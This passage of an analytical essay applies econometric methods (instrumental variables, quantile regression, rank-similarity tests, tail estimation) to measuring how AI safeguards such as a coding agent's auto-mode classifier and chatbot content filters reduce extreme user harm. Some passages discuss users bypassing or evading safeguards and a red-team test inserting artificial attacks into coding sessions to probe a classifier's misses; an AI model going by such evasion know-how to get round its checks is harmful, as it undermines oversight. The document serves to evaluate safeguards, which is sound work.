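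Marx applied this method to an experiment in Oregon that offered public health insurance to randomly selected adults, most of whom never visited an emergency room. An earlier analysis had extended the trend in average effects linearly and predicted that insurance would reduce emergency-room use among never-takers. Marx's method predicted that insurance would increase their use on every measure but one, for which it predicted only that use would not fall. Both analyses used the same experiment, but they reached opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions about people who were never observed with insurance.

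## Whether deployment offers a valid instrument

In the invented example, a coin toss decided which accounts received the filter, and all three approaches relied on it. A developer with real logs has to find a substitute for the coin toss. The substitute must change whether people have the safeguard (relevance), be unrelated to how harmful they would be (independence) and affect harm only through the safeguard (the exclusion restriction). The complier approach also requires that there are no defiers.

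Existing products offer several candidates, which fail in different ways:

| Candidate | Changes use? | Unrelated to users' harmfulness? | No other effect on harm? | No defiers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default, which differed between plans | Probably | No | Doubtful | Depends on how we define D |
| Gemini's default, which changed with the model | Probably | No | No | Probably |
| A classifier score just above a cutoff | Yes | Yes, near the cutoff | Yes, if any warning counts as part of the safeguard | Probably |
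| An outage or rate limit | Briefly | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| A randomly assigned default | Yes, but perhaps not in the tail | Yes | Depends on the design | Yes, if the other group can't get the safeguard |

### The change of default in Claude Code

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Hall (2026) confirms the date in *PSA*. Auto mode stayed opt-in for Enterprise customers and for API and cloud-provider users. An update on 25 September extended the default to every plan, according to the Chinese-language beginner's guide *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026). The plans therefore had different defaults for six weeks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* ties the wider default to version 2.1.283, so people on the other plans who put off updating kept the old default for longer.

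The user's plan, the most obvious instrument, fails the independence condition. A student on Pro and a bank's engineer on Enterprise differ in what they could break and in who checks their work. Anthropic delayed the change for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it. The delay was sensible if these customers have more to lose, but the same difference makes them a poor comparison group.

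An analyst could instead take the change in harm on the plans that switched and subtract the change over the same weeks on the plans that did not. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the two sets of plans. It assumes that harm would otherwise have changed by the same amount on both, which is a strong assumption for an extreme percentile. Suppose the 99.9th percentile is 50 on one set of plans and 20 on the other, and a new model raises everyone's harm by 10%. The percentiles rise by 5 and 2, and the analyst wrongly attributes the difference of 3 to the new default.

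On 7 August, a week before the default changed, Anthropic also stopped charging users on the four plans for the extra tokens that the auto mode classifier uses. The lower price would not damage the instrument if it only led more people to choose auto mode, but people already in auto mode could now get more work out of the agent for the same money, and more actions mean more chances of an accident. The effect is probably small, because the classifier uses few tokens. An analyst could also examine the week between the two changes separately, although Anthropic announced the new default on 7 August too.

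The notices are a bigger worry. Users who had never chosen a default received a notice inside the product, and those who had chosen a different one might see a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Anthropic's announcement also reported that paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89% of the same commands. Someone who read this and kept manual approval might check commands more carefully, which would reduce harm without any change in D.

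The new default changed nothing for users with pinned settings or for teams whose administrator had set a default. These users weaken the instrument, but they also provide a useful check. If harm among them changed in mid-August on the plans that switched and not on the others, something besides the default must have caused it. The check can't detect the effect of the notices, since users with pinned settings presumably didn't get them.

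Noncompliance was also two-sided. Anthropic makes auto mode available to users on every provider, so the opt-in plans included always-takers. The first release was closer to one-sided. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Team users got the mode a few days before Enterprise and API users, who had no access in the meantime. But a few days is too short to measure rare harms, and the plans differed then as well.

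Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a bug that started the first session after a fresh installation in manual mode for some users whose assigned default was auto mode. The bug slightly weakens the instrument but does not bias it, provided the analyst sets Z to the assigned default rather than the mode in which the session began.

Whether there are defiers depends on the definition of D, because Claude Code has more than two modes. Suppose D = 1 means that either the user or the classifier checks the agent's actions, and D = 0 means bypass mode. Some users are compliers because they would tire of approving actions under the old default and switch to bypass mode, but would stay in auto mode under the new one. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because this kind of fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks. Other users are defiers because they would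 approve actions by hand under the old default, but would switch to bypass mode under the new one once the classifier had blocked something they wanted.

If D = 1 means auto mode only, this problem mostly disappears, but D = 0 then includes both manual approval and running with no checks at all. Manual approval also varies a good deal. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking them.

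### Gemini's new default

Google turned Gemini's adjustable filters off by default starting with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so developers who upgraded without changing their settings got a new model and a new default at the same time. The new model may refuse more requests or answer harmful ones more competently, and either would change harm directly. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that the filters have no versions of their own, and that Google doesn't change them for a model it has already released but may change them for the next one. The model, the filter and the default can therefore all change at once, and an analyst can't separate their effects using the log. Independence fails too, because developers choose when to upgrade.

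A developer doesn't need an instrument to work out which responses Gemini's filters would have blocked at each threshold. The filters give the model no feedback when they block a response, so the developer can use the BLOCK_NONE setting and apply each threshold to the returned ratings. The ratings don't show how users would have reacted to the blocks, such as by giving up or rephrasing the request.

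### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

A classifier's cutoff can serve as an instrument because cases just above and just below it are nearly alike. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* applied a fuzzy regression discontinuity design to 412 million Facebook comments that 1.3 million American adults posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cutoff from the default view, and it deleted comments above a higher cutoff and warned their authors. The score alone did not determine deletion, because user reports could lead Facebook to delete a low-scoring comment and other systems could spare a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later rule-breaking at the deletion cutoff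 by the jump in the chance of deletion. This gives the average effect for comments that Facebook would delete above the cutoff but not below it.

Among people without a recent violation, deleting a comment reduced the number of their later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The reduction was 0.12 comments in the following week, about half the 0.23 recorded for people just below the cutoff, and 0.19 over four weeks. These users also posted 4.6 fewer comments of any kind in the first week, but that effect had faded by the fourth. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author's later behaviour.

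The study also passed two standard checks. Scores did not bunch on one side of the cutoff, as they would if people had adjusted their comments to stay below it. Commenters' earlier rule-breaking did not jump at the cutoff either, which suggests that people on the two sides were alike. Without randomisation, logged data can hardly provide better evidence of independence.

However, the design measures only the effect of moderating one borderline comment, while a developer wants to know the effect of having a filter all month. Comments that score far above the cutoff contribute nothing to the estimate. The deletion results also compare deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment up, because Facebook had already hidden comments just below the higher cutoff for deletion.

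Another finding is that in threads with at most 20 comments, deleting one comment also reduced rule-breaking by other participants. This conflicts with the assumption, which every method in this area relies on, that users don't affect one another.

Deletion and hiding may differ in their effects because only deletion comes with a warning. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. The filter in the first trial reduced views of offensive comments by 12%, and a stronger one in the second reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. People did not create less offensive content in either trial. Grüning and Katsaros point out that Facebook tells authors when it deletes a comment but not when it hides one. They have not tested this explanation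 directly, but if it is right, a change of default that comes with a notice can affect users' behaviour through the notice as well as through the safeguard.

Newer studies have used the same design on X, which displays a user-written fact-check (a Community Note) once its helpfulness score reaches 0.4. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compared posts whose notes scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Displaying the note roughly doubled the odds that the post was later deleted. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) used the cutoff to study whether people keep writing notes after X first publishes one of theirs. Neither study examines an AI safeguard or the upper percentiles of harm.

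Effects are also harder to estimate when a cutoff applies to the same person repeatedly. If a filter blocks someone's request on Monday, that person may write a different request on Tuesday, with a different score. After ten requests, there are 1,024 possible sequences of blocks and passes, far too many to estimate an effect for each. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) instead estimates the effect of moving the cutoff slightly. That estimate helps a developer decide whether to make a filter a little stricter, but it is little help in deciding whether to make the filter compulsory.

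An AI developer could study a chatbot's output filter by comparing what users do after responses that score just above and just below the cutoff. The analyst should use only the first attempt at each request. Otherwise, users who rephrase a request until a response gets through would add many responses just below the cutoff, and these users are probably more determined than average.

### Outages and rate limits

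When a service is overloaded, it may send a request to a cheaper model or skip a check. freeCodeCamp argues that such fallbacks make a good instrument because they depend on total traffic, not on what a particular user asked. In its simulation of 50,000 users, 15% of requests fall back at random. The instrumental-variable estimate is 5.99 percentage points, compared with a true effect of 6, while ordinary regression gives 3.3. But because the simulation assigns fallbacks at random, they are independent of who the user is. On a real service they may not be, since traffic peaks when certain kinds of people are at work, and where each account has its own limit, the heaviest users reach it most often.

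The exclusion restriction is even harder to defend. Overload slows responses, so some users may give up and others may resend the same request repeatedly. freeCodeCamp warns that frequent fallbacks can affect the outcome directly in this way. A substitute model also has its own rate of harmful answers. If the usual model answers 1% of dangerous requests and the substitute answers 5%, harmful answers to those requests rise fivefold even if the filter works throughout.

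A failure of the safeguard alone, while the main model keeps running, would be a cleaner instrument, but its value depends on how the product handles the failure. According to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026), an unattended run now ends with an error if auto mode can't check an action. The failure therefore stops the work as well as the checking, so the agent can do no further damage in that run.

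We can test the instrument on users who had already switched the safeguard off, because the outage can't change their D. If their harm rises or falls during the outage, the outage affects harm in some way other than through D.

Even an outage that passed this test would be too short to be much use. A one-hour outage takes up 0.14% of a 30-day month, so it barely changes anyone's exposure to the safeguard over the month. The analyst could measure harm during that hour instead, but the 99.9th percentile of harm in one hour may well be zero, and an hour of data wouldn't show how people behave once they have had time to find a workaround.

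### Randomly assigned defaults

Randomisation ensures independence because a coin toss can't depend on what users intend, who employs them or how dangerous their work is. It balances these characteristics on average even if nobody has recorded them. Anthropic could have changed the default for a random half of accounts within each plan during the same six weeks, with the same charges and notices for both halves. Differences between plans would then not have biased the comparison.

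Randomly assigning the default does not guarantee the exclusion restriction, so the developer has to keep everything else the same for both groups. Random assignment also does not rule out defiers unless noncompliance is one-sided. Assigning the default by person or payment method rather than by account would make it harder for people to avoid the filter by opening new accounts until one starts without it.

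The Facebook researchers object to randomised moderation on ethical grounds. Leaving some users unmoderated exposes others to content that may harm them, and malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. The objection is strong when a developer would have to remove a safeguard that already works, especially since the victims of an abusive image never agreed to an experiment.

The ethical objection to randomizing safeguards is much weaker when the experiment only adds protection. A developer can give a new filter to a random half of accounts first and to the rest a month later, while keeping every existing safeguard on for everyone. Nobody is less safe than before the experiment, though the second half waits longer for a filter that may help. A developer who already has good evidence that the filter works should keep that wait short, but many launches are gradual anyway.

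The Nextdoor trials followed this pattern. Members in the test group had the filter on by default, while the others saw posts unfiltered. In the first trial, test members could turn the filter off for each post, but they used the switch in under 1% of the cases where it appeared, so nearly everyone was a complier. That is unlikely to carry over to a filter against abusive images, because the Nextdoor filter protected the person who controlled the switch, who had little reason to turn it off.

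Adding a new layer of protection at random can measure the effect of that layer on top of the existing ones, but not the effect of the whole system. The developer also has to plan the randomization before everyone has the new layer.

### Experiments that adapt as they go

A developer can also adjust the experiment while it runs. Oprescu, Cho and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Non-Compliance*, study trials in which the researcher can randomise only an encouragement, such as a default, and can change the odds as results come in. For people with the same recorded characteristics, the main part of the estimate's variance is proportional to

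(1/c²) × [σ₁²/p + σ₀²/(1 − p)],

where c is the share of compliers, p is the probability of receiving the encouragement, and σ₁ and σ₀ measure how noisy outcomes are with and without the encouragement. Halving the share of compliers quadruples the variance if the noise stays the same. The best choice of p is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₀), which puts more people in the noisier group.

For a safeguard, the most efficient design can conflict with ethics. If harm is three times as noisy without the filter, that design leaves three-quarters of accounts without it. Leaving only a tenth without it would require nearly six times as many accounts for the same precision, so the number of unprotected accounts would fall by only about a quarter. Stopping early is a more practical way to limit the harm. The method's confidence intervals remain valid whenever the developer stops, so the experiment can end as soon as the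 answer is clear.

The method estimates an average effect for everyone, not a percentile. To include never-takers, it assumes that the treatment effect doesn't depend on whether someone is a complier, after adjusting for recorded characteristics. This assumption differs from rank similarity, but both use other people's behaviour to predict how never-takers would respond. The variance formula is also unreliable when harm has a heavy tail. In the invented example, the variance of harm without the filter is infinite, so the formula gives no usable value for p.

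### When an instrument fades in the tail

The first-stage F-statistic, the usual test of relevance, measures how strongly the instrument predicts treatment across all users, so it can fail to detect that an instrument is weak only in the tail. In freeCodeCamp's simulation, the statistic is 3,781, far above the traditional rule-of-thumb threshold of 10. A large trial would pass just as easily in the invented example, where the default changes whether 80% of users have the filter.

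But never-takers are 20% of users and 69% of those above the 99.9th percentile without the filter. This share stays the same further out because the two groups' tails shrink at the same rate. If never-takers have a heavier tail, the share keeps rising. The last column of the table replaces their tail of 9/y², which is (3/y)², with (3/y) to the power 1.5:

| Percentile of harm without the filter | Never-takers among users above it, original example | Never-takers among users above it, heavier tail |
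|---|---|---|
| 99th | 69% | 87% |
| 99.9th | 69% | 93% |
| 99.99th | 69% | 97% |

Suppose each half of the trial has a million accounts. In the original example, the 99.9th percentile in the half without the filter is 51.0, so 1,000 accounts in that half exceed it, compared with 769 in the half that received the filter. Chance typically changes this difference of 231 by about 40, so the effect of the default is easy to see. With the heavier tail, the 99.9th percentile without the filter is 107.6, and the two counts are 1,000 and 948. The difference of 52 could easily be chance, even though the filter still halves every complier's harm.

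The full-rank condition for IVQR still holds in the second case, but the estimate depends on very few accounts. Of the 1,000 accounts per million that may exceed the threshold, 931 are never-takers, which leaves 69 compliers to determine the percentile with the filter on. If chance raised that 931 by 5%, only about 22 would be left. The estimated percentile would rise from 54 to about 95, and a filter that halves harm would seem to reduce it by about an eighth.

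Imbens and Rubin's subtraction gives the number of compliers whose harm without the filter would exceed any given level, so a developer can check directly whether the instrument is relevant above that level. Above the 99.9th percentile, compliers are 31% of accounts in the original example but only 7% with the heavier tail.

Claude Code's records suggest this could be a problem in practice. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. If the people most likely to cause severe damage have also pinned bypass mode as their default, the change in August did not affect which mode they used. A randomly assigned default would not affect it either, unless the developer also made bypass mode harder to reach for some accounts.

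## Whether users keep their harm rank under a safeguard

Even a randomly assigned default can't show how a safeguard would affect never-takers, the users who would have it off under either default. IVQR predicts their response by assuming rank similarity, which means that users who choose a setting for the same reasons have the same distribution of harm ranks with and without the safeguard. How believable this is depends on why users cause harm and what they know when they choose.

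### When ranks are likely to hold

The assumption that users keep their harm rank is plausible for accidental harm by a coding agent. How often an agent runs a destructive command depends largely on how much work the user gives it and how dangerous that work is. Suppose a classifier stops about nine in ten of these commands for every user. A user with 200 destructive commands a month would then have about 20, and a user with 50 would have about 5, so users would stay in roughly the same order.

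Rank similarity can hold even when chance affects people's ranks. Dong and Shen (2015), in *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation*, imagine giving a test to some students and to an exact clone of each. A student and their clone would often score differently by chance, but over many repetitions both would have the same distribution of ranks.

Yu (2016) points out in *Testing Conditional Rank Similarity With and Without Covariates* that rank similarity can hold even when a person's harm ranks with the safeguard on and off are unrelated. If users' choice of setting were unrelated to their harm, compliers and never-takers would each be spread evenly over the ranks in both states, however much individual users' ranks changed between them.

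Users must also choose without knowing how the safeguard would affect them in particular. Someone who turns off auto mode because their employer requires manual approval, or because they dislike new features, meets this condition. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that adjusting for recorded characteristics can make the condition more plausible. For example, if people who work on live systems prefer manual approval and also gain less from the classifier, an analyst can limit the comparison to people in that group.

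### When users know what the safeguard would block

Wüthrich reports that the economists James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil object that rank similarity rules out choices based on a person's own gain from treatment. A result in Dong and Shen explains why. Under rank similarity, a person's expected effect is an average of the quantile treatment effects, weighted by the person's chance of being at each rank. Two people with the same chances therefore have the same expected effect, so a difference in their choices can't come from one expecting to gain more.

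People often know more about their gains than the analyst does. *Testing the Correlated Random Coefficient Model* (Heckman, Schmierer and Urzua, 2009) describes models in which people choose a treatment partly because of gains that they can see and the economist can't. Roy's hunters and fishermen choose this way, as do some users of AI safeguards. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Anyone who wants the agent to do one of these things has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so the safeguard goes off just when it would have had an effect. Regular users soon learn what it stops, and at Gusto about 10% of sessions include a block.

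Choices of this kind can bias IVQR in either direction. Suppose two users would each make 95 abusive images a month without a filter. The filter would catch nearly everything the first user makes, but the second uses coded wording that it doesn't recognise. If the first switches the filter off and the second leaves it on, the first is a never-taker and the second is a complier. IVQR predicts the never-taker's response from the complier, who evades the filter, so it understates the benefit of making the filter compulsory.

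Uneven coverage changes users' harm ranks even if nobody changes their behaviour. A filter that recognises nudity but not sexualised swimwear lowers the rank of people who make nude images, so people who make swimwear images move up without making any more of them. This has a limited effect on the estimates if both groups are equally common among compliers and never-takers who do the same amount of harm, but a much larger one if one group is much more likely to switch the filter off.

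Adaptation is the most worrying case because nobody can detect it in logs beforehand. Never-takers have no reason to learn a workaround while they can still switch the safeguard off. If the developer removes the off switch, the most determined never-takers have the strongest reason to look for a workaround, and some will find one that lets them carry on as before.

### How large the error could be

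In the invented example, the filter halves every complier's harm, and IVQR estimates that a compulsory filter would lower the 99.9th percentile of harm by 25.5. The table shows the true effect under different assumptions about never-takers.

| Never-takers' harm with the filter, as a share of their harm without it | Never-takers among the worst 0.1% with the filter on for everyone | True effect | IVQR estimate |
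|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | −36.2 | −25.5 |
| 50% | 69% | −25.5 | −25.5 |
| 75% | 84% | −16.2 | −25.5 |
| 100% | 90% | −6.3 | −25.5 |

The estimate is the same in every row because the log has no data on never-takers with the filter on. It is correct only in the second row, where never-takers make up the same share of the worst users with the filter as without it.

In the last row, where the filter does nothing for never-takers, IVQR overstates the effect fourfold. A developer who trusted the estimate might make the filter compulsory, which would give never-takers false alarms without reducing harm any further.

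### Statistical tests of rank similarity

Several economists have devised partial tests of whether ranks persist.

Dong and Shen compare people with the same recorded characteristics. They estimate compliers' outcome percentiles with and without the treatment, then check whether each person's outcome is below the chosen percentile for their own treatment status. Under rank similarity, the share of people below it should be the same in both randomly assigned groups, for every set of characteristics. Never-takers and always-takers contribute equally to both groups because the instrument doesn't change their treatment. Any difference must therefore come from compliers, so the test covers only them.

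They applied the test to 5,102 men and 6,102 women in the JTPA job-training trial, grouping them by characteristics such as age, education and recent work. It strongly rejected rank similarity for both sexes. For men, it rejected at 13 of the 15 points tested between the 15th and 85th percentiles. For women, the rejections were mostly in the lower tail. As a check, they used age, which training can't change, as the outcome, and the test did not reject rank similarity. Training had little measurable effect on the lower percentiles of men's earnings, but the rejection means some men may have gained while others fell behind.

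This is strong evidence that a treatment can reorder people, but it isn't direct evidence against IVQR. Dong and Shen explain that their test concerns ranks among all compliers, while IVQR needs rank similarity only among people with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose a filter cuts harm by 90% for users who write in English and by 10% for users who write in Hindi. The Hindi users then rise in the overall harm ranking and the test rejects rank similarity, even if every user keeps the same rank within their language group. An analyst who adjusts for language could still use IVQR.

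A study can also pass the test because its sample is too small to detect a change in ranks. In one simulation, people chose their treatment and their ranks changed systematically. A test at seven percentiles detected the change in 5% of samples of 500 people and 99% of samples of 2,500. A safeguard study could have millions of accounts, but few of them would be near the 99.9th percentile.

Frandsen and Lefgren (2018), in *Testing Rank Similarity*, address a similar question with a regression test. Dong and Shen describe an earlier version of this test as a comparison of average ranks, again among people with the same characteristics. When people choose their treatment, the comparison also depends on those whose choice the instrument changes. Frandsen and Lefgren applied the test to Tennessee's STAR experiment, which randomly assigned young pupils to classes of different sizes, and found systematic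 changes in rank that were large enough to matter. In Dong and Shen's own analysis of STAR, boys gained from small classes, which narrowed the gap between boys' and girls' scores and may explain some of these changes.

Average rank is a poor measure of changes in the extreme tail. If one in a thousand members of a group fell from the top of the ranking to the middle, the group's average rank would fall by only 0.0005. The test would almost certainly miss this change, even though the safeguard would have moved the group's worst users out of the tail.

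*Testing rank similarity in the local average treatment effects model* (Kim and Park, 2022) compares different groups of compliers, which requires an instrument with at least three values or more than one instrument. The paper illustrates the test with the effect of having children on women's work. Adding a version of the filter with a hard-to-find off switch would give two such groups. Ready compliers would keep the filter in either version, while reluctant compliers would keep it only in the new version, because they don't find the switch.

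Yu independently developed a closely related test, and the invented example can illustrate one version of it. Suppose the reluctant compliers are former never-takers, whose harm without the filter has the same 9/y² tail.

1. Find the harm level that one in 1,000 ready compliers exceeds without the filter. It is 31.6, and 9 in 1,000 reluctant compliers exceed it.
2. Find the level that one in 1,000 ready compliers exceeds with the filter. It is 15.8.
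3. Count the reluctant compliers who exceed 15.8 with the filter. Under rank similarity, the answer is again 9 in 1,000. If the filter does nothing for them, it is 36 in 1,000, and the test rejects.

This is the most useful of the tests for a safeguard because it covers some people who would have switched the filter off if that had been easy. It still doesn't cover people who would switch it off however hard that was. Yu applied the tests to schooling and wage data that Chernozhukov and Hansen had analysed, and reports that the results support using IVQR there. But Yu also explains that data can refute rank similarity but never verify it, because no sample includes never-takers' outcomes with the treatment.

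A test of this kind has no power with only two defaults, and Yu shows that adding recorded characteristics doesn't help. If compliers with the same characteristics all have their harm halved, they keep their order among themselves, so Dong and Shen's test would also pass in every row of the table of never-takers' responses. Beyhum, Florens and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for homogeneous treatment effects in linear and nonparametric instrumental variable models*, add that Dong and Shen's test and Kim and Park's both assume there are no defiers, so a rejection could instead mean that there are some.

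Yu also drops the highest and lowest percentiles from the tests, partly because they are hard to estimate and partly because many economists think rank similarity is more likely to hold there. A very rich person, for example, usually remains very rich after a social programme such as a training course, which does little to their earnings. This argument applies poorly to safeguards, because an abuse filter acts mainly on the people at the top of the harm distribution, who also get the most practice at evading it.

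### What records from before a rollout add

AI developers often have a detailed record of each user's behaviour before the safeguard existed, which the economists lacked. If a developer introduces a filter in July, the June log contains every established user's harm without it, including the harm for users who later switch it off.

These records can improve Dong and Shen's test. An analyst can group users by their harm in June and check whether compliers in the worst 1% that month are as likely to be among the worst in July with the filter as without it. This tests whether ranks persist much more directly than grouping users by age or country. The test still covers only compliers, and it leaves out people who open new accounts, who may include users the developer has banned.

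Earlier records can also show whether the offer of a filter changes never-takers' behaviour. Sawada (2021), in *Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions*, uses earlier records in a similar way to analyse an experiment in Morocco that gave randomly chosen villages access to small loans. The standard analysis assumes that access doesn't affect people who don't borrow. Sawada drops this assumption and uses a survey from before the experiment to predict what both borrowers and non-borrowers would have done without access. The standard estimate of the effect on borrowers was 2.2 times Sawada's, but both were too imprecise for the difference to be statistically significant.

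An analyst would use the accounts without the filter to learn how ranks in June translate into harm in July, then predict the July harm of the accounts that switched the filter off if nobody had offered them one. If their actual harm is higher than predicted, the offer probably provoked them, and the exclusion restriction fails.

The method can't show what never-takers would do with the filter on. Sawada assumes only that ranks in the earlier survey resemble ranks without the treatment, and warns that the earlier survey is generally hard to relate to outcomes with the treatment. We can learn a lot from a user's harm in June about how much abuse that person wants to produce, but very little about how they would react to a refusal.

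### Replaying logged prompts

Developers can go further by running old prompts or outputs through a safeguard that was off at the time. Economists have no equivalent, since they can't observe how a worker who skipped a training course last year would have done after taking it. Replay covers never-takers, whose unfiltered outputs are already in the log. If the safeguard only checks finished outputs, the developer can reuse the logged ones. If it changes the model's answers, the developer has to generate new ones, preferably several for each prompt.

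Replay gives every user two harm totals for the same month, so the developer can calculate each user's rank with and without the filter. If never-takers are 69% of the worst 0.1% without the filter and 85% after replay, the filter is missing much of what they do, and rank similarity fails even before anyone adapts. Replay can reveal uneven coverage that the tests would miss, provided that a judge separate from the filter scores the remaining outputs.

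Replay's weakness is that it holds users' behaviour fixed. Suppose the filter blocks each harmful request half the time. In replay, never-takers' harm then falls by half, and the estimated effect is −25.5, the same as under IVQR. But if never-takers retry every blocked request once, and the filter again blocks half of the retries, three-quarters of their requests eventually succeed and the effect is −16.2. With two retries it is −11.3. Replay can also understate the reduction in harm, because some users give up after a refusal, as Kireyev found, and would never send the later prompts in the log.

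For agents, replay is reliable only up to the first blocked action. When auto mode blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The log after the first block therefore doesn't show how the session would have gone if that action had been blocked.

Within these limits, replay can reveal new failures that an improved overall catch rate would hide. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and ran them through the auto mode classifier before and after Anthropic improved it. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

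### A study with both outcomes for the same command

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers comes closest to recording both potential outcomes. Partway through each tester's coding session, the research company running the study replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic's auto mode classifier judged the same commands.

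| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An ordinary randomised trial would give only the totals, which are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 116 commands that only the tester would have stopped. The paired data contain 6. This means that in just 0.6% of cases, moving from manual approval to auto mode would have let through a command that the tester would have stopped, so the assumption that the new safeguard never raises harm is nearly correct here.

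The pairing also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. If both had checked every command, 110 would have got through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands it misses are also harder for people to spot.

These results support the favourable case for rank similarity, in which harm is accidental and the safeguard removes most of it. They don't cover people who want the harmful result, since the testers had no reason to want the dangerous command and did not choose how the agent's actions were checked. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't be used to rank users by their harm over a month.

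Users' harm ranks could change systematically if some users work in longer sessions than others. Testers approving commands manually blocked about 17% of dangerous ones early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Suppose one user's agent attempts 100 dangerous commands, all late in long sessions, and another's attempts 110, all early in short ones. Under manual approval, about 95 of the first user's commands get through and about 91 of the second's. With the classifier, about 11 and 12 get through, so their ranks reverse. A difference of this size reorders only users who cause similar amounts of harm, so it would matter little in a tail where the worst users do several times as much harm as those just below them.

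## Whether the tail of a rare harm can be estimated

Even with a randomly assigned default and stable ranks, an estimate at the 99.9th percentile depends on one user in a thousand. Its accuracy depends on how unequal harm is among those users, how long each log runs and how many accounts the trial includes.

### Rare harms and heavy tails

A harm is rare if few users or outputs involve it. It is heavy-tailed if the worst cases are many times as large as the ordinary bad ones. The harm in the Grok sample was rare, but far more concentrated than chance would produce. Nine users had about 34 confirmed cases each. If all 19,998 users had been equally likely to have each of the 1,526 confirmed cases, only one or two users would have had three or more.

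The tail index, α, measures how heavy a tail is. It is the power at which the chance of exceeding y falls as y grows:

P(Y > y) ≈ c/y^α for large y,

where c is a constant. In the invented example α is 2, so ten times as much harm is 100 times as rare. If α were 1.5, it would be only about 32 times as rare, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

A power law of this kind can suit counts of harmful outputs or losses in money, because these have no ceiling or a very high one. It can't describe the share of a user's outputs that are harmful, because a share can't exceed 1. If 1% of users had a harmful share above 0.2 and α were 2, the formula would put 0.04% of users above 1. A severity score from 0 to 10 has the same problem, so an analyst who wants to weight harms by severity should use a measure such as money lost or the number of people affected.

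Rates need to be transformed before their tail is fitted. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the probability p that a given query produces a harmful output. They replace p with −log(−log p), which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line: 0.0001 becomes −2.2, 0.5 becomes 0.37 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. They fit the tail on this scale and then transform it back, so no forecast can exceed 1.

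### What short logs do to rates

A log of 1,000 outputs is too short to estimate a user's rate of harmful outputs accurately if the true rate is one in 10,000. There is about a 90% chance that the log contains no harmful outputs, which gives an estimate of zero. If it contains any, the estimate is at least one in 1,000, or ten times the true rate.

Suppose every user has a true rate of 1 harmful output in 10,000 and a log of 1,000 outputs. About 0.5% of users will have two or more harmful outputs in their logs, and about 0.02% will have three or more. The 99.9th percentile of the recorded rate is therefore 2 in 1,000, twenty times the true rate that every user shares. If a safeguard halves everyone's true rate, 0.12% of users will still have two or more harmful outputs. That is above 0.1%, so the percentile stays at 2 in 1,000, but the share of users with at least one harmful output falls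 from 9.5% to 4.9%.

Differences in log length also distort a ranking of users by their rate of harmful outputs. One harmful output in a log of 20 gives a rate of 5%, so light users who were unlucky fill the top of the ranking.

This matters when a developer uses last month's count to predict next month's. It doesn't matter if Y is just the number of harmful outputs in a month, which the log gives exactly, apart from labelling errors. In the example before the safeguard, users with two or more harmful outputs in June would average 0.1 in July. If the developer switched on a filter for these users after June, it would therefore seem to cut their harmful outputs by about 95% even if it did nothing. Leaving the filter off for a random half of them would reveal the mistake.

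Developers can reduce the noise by running logged prompts many times, and Angell and colleagues found a way to do this with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. To estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. Adding up the estimated probabilities for a user's prompts gives the expected number of harmful outputs, which is less noisy than a count from running each prompt once. The method requires a reliable judge of harm and access to the model's weights, which the developer has.

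### How many users a trial needs

The simplest thing to test is whether a default lowers the share of users above a fixed level of harm. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, each half of the trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

users, where p₀ and p₁ are the shares above that level without and with the filter as the default. For the invented example, this gives:

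| Percentile without the filter | Harm level | Share above it without the filter | Share above it with the default | Users needed in each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th | 16.1 | 1% | 0.77% | 26,000 |
| 99.9th | 51.0 | 0.1% | 0.077% | 260,000 |
| 99.99th | 161 | 0.01% | 0.0077% | 2.6 million |

A trial with 100,000 users in each half would have only about a 41% chance of detecting the effect at the 99.9th percentile. In the version of the example where never-takers have a heavier tail, compliers are so scarce at the top that the trial would need about 5.7 million users in each half.

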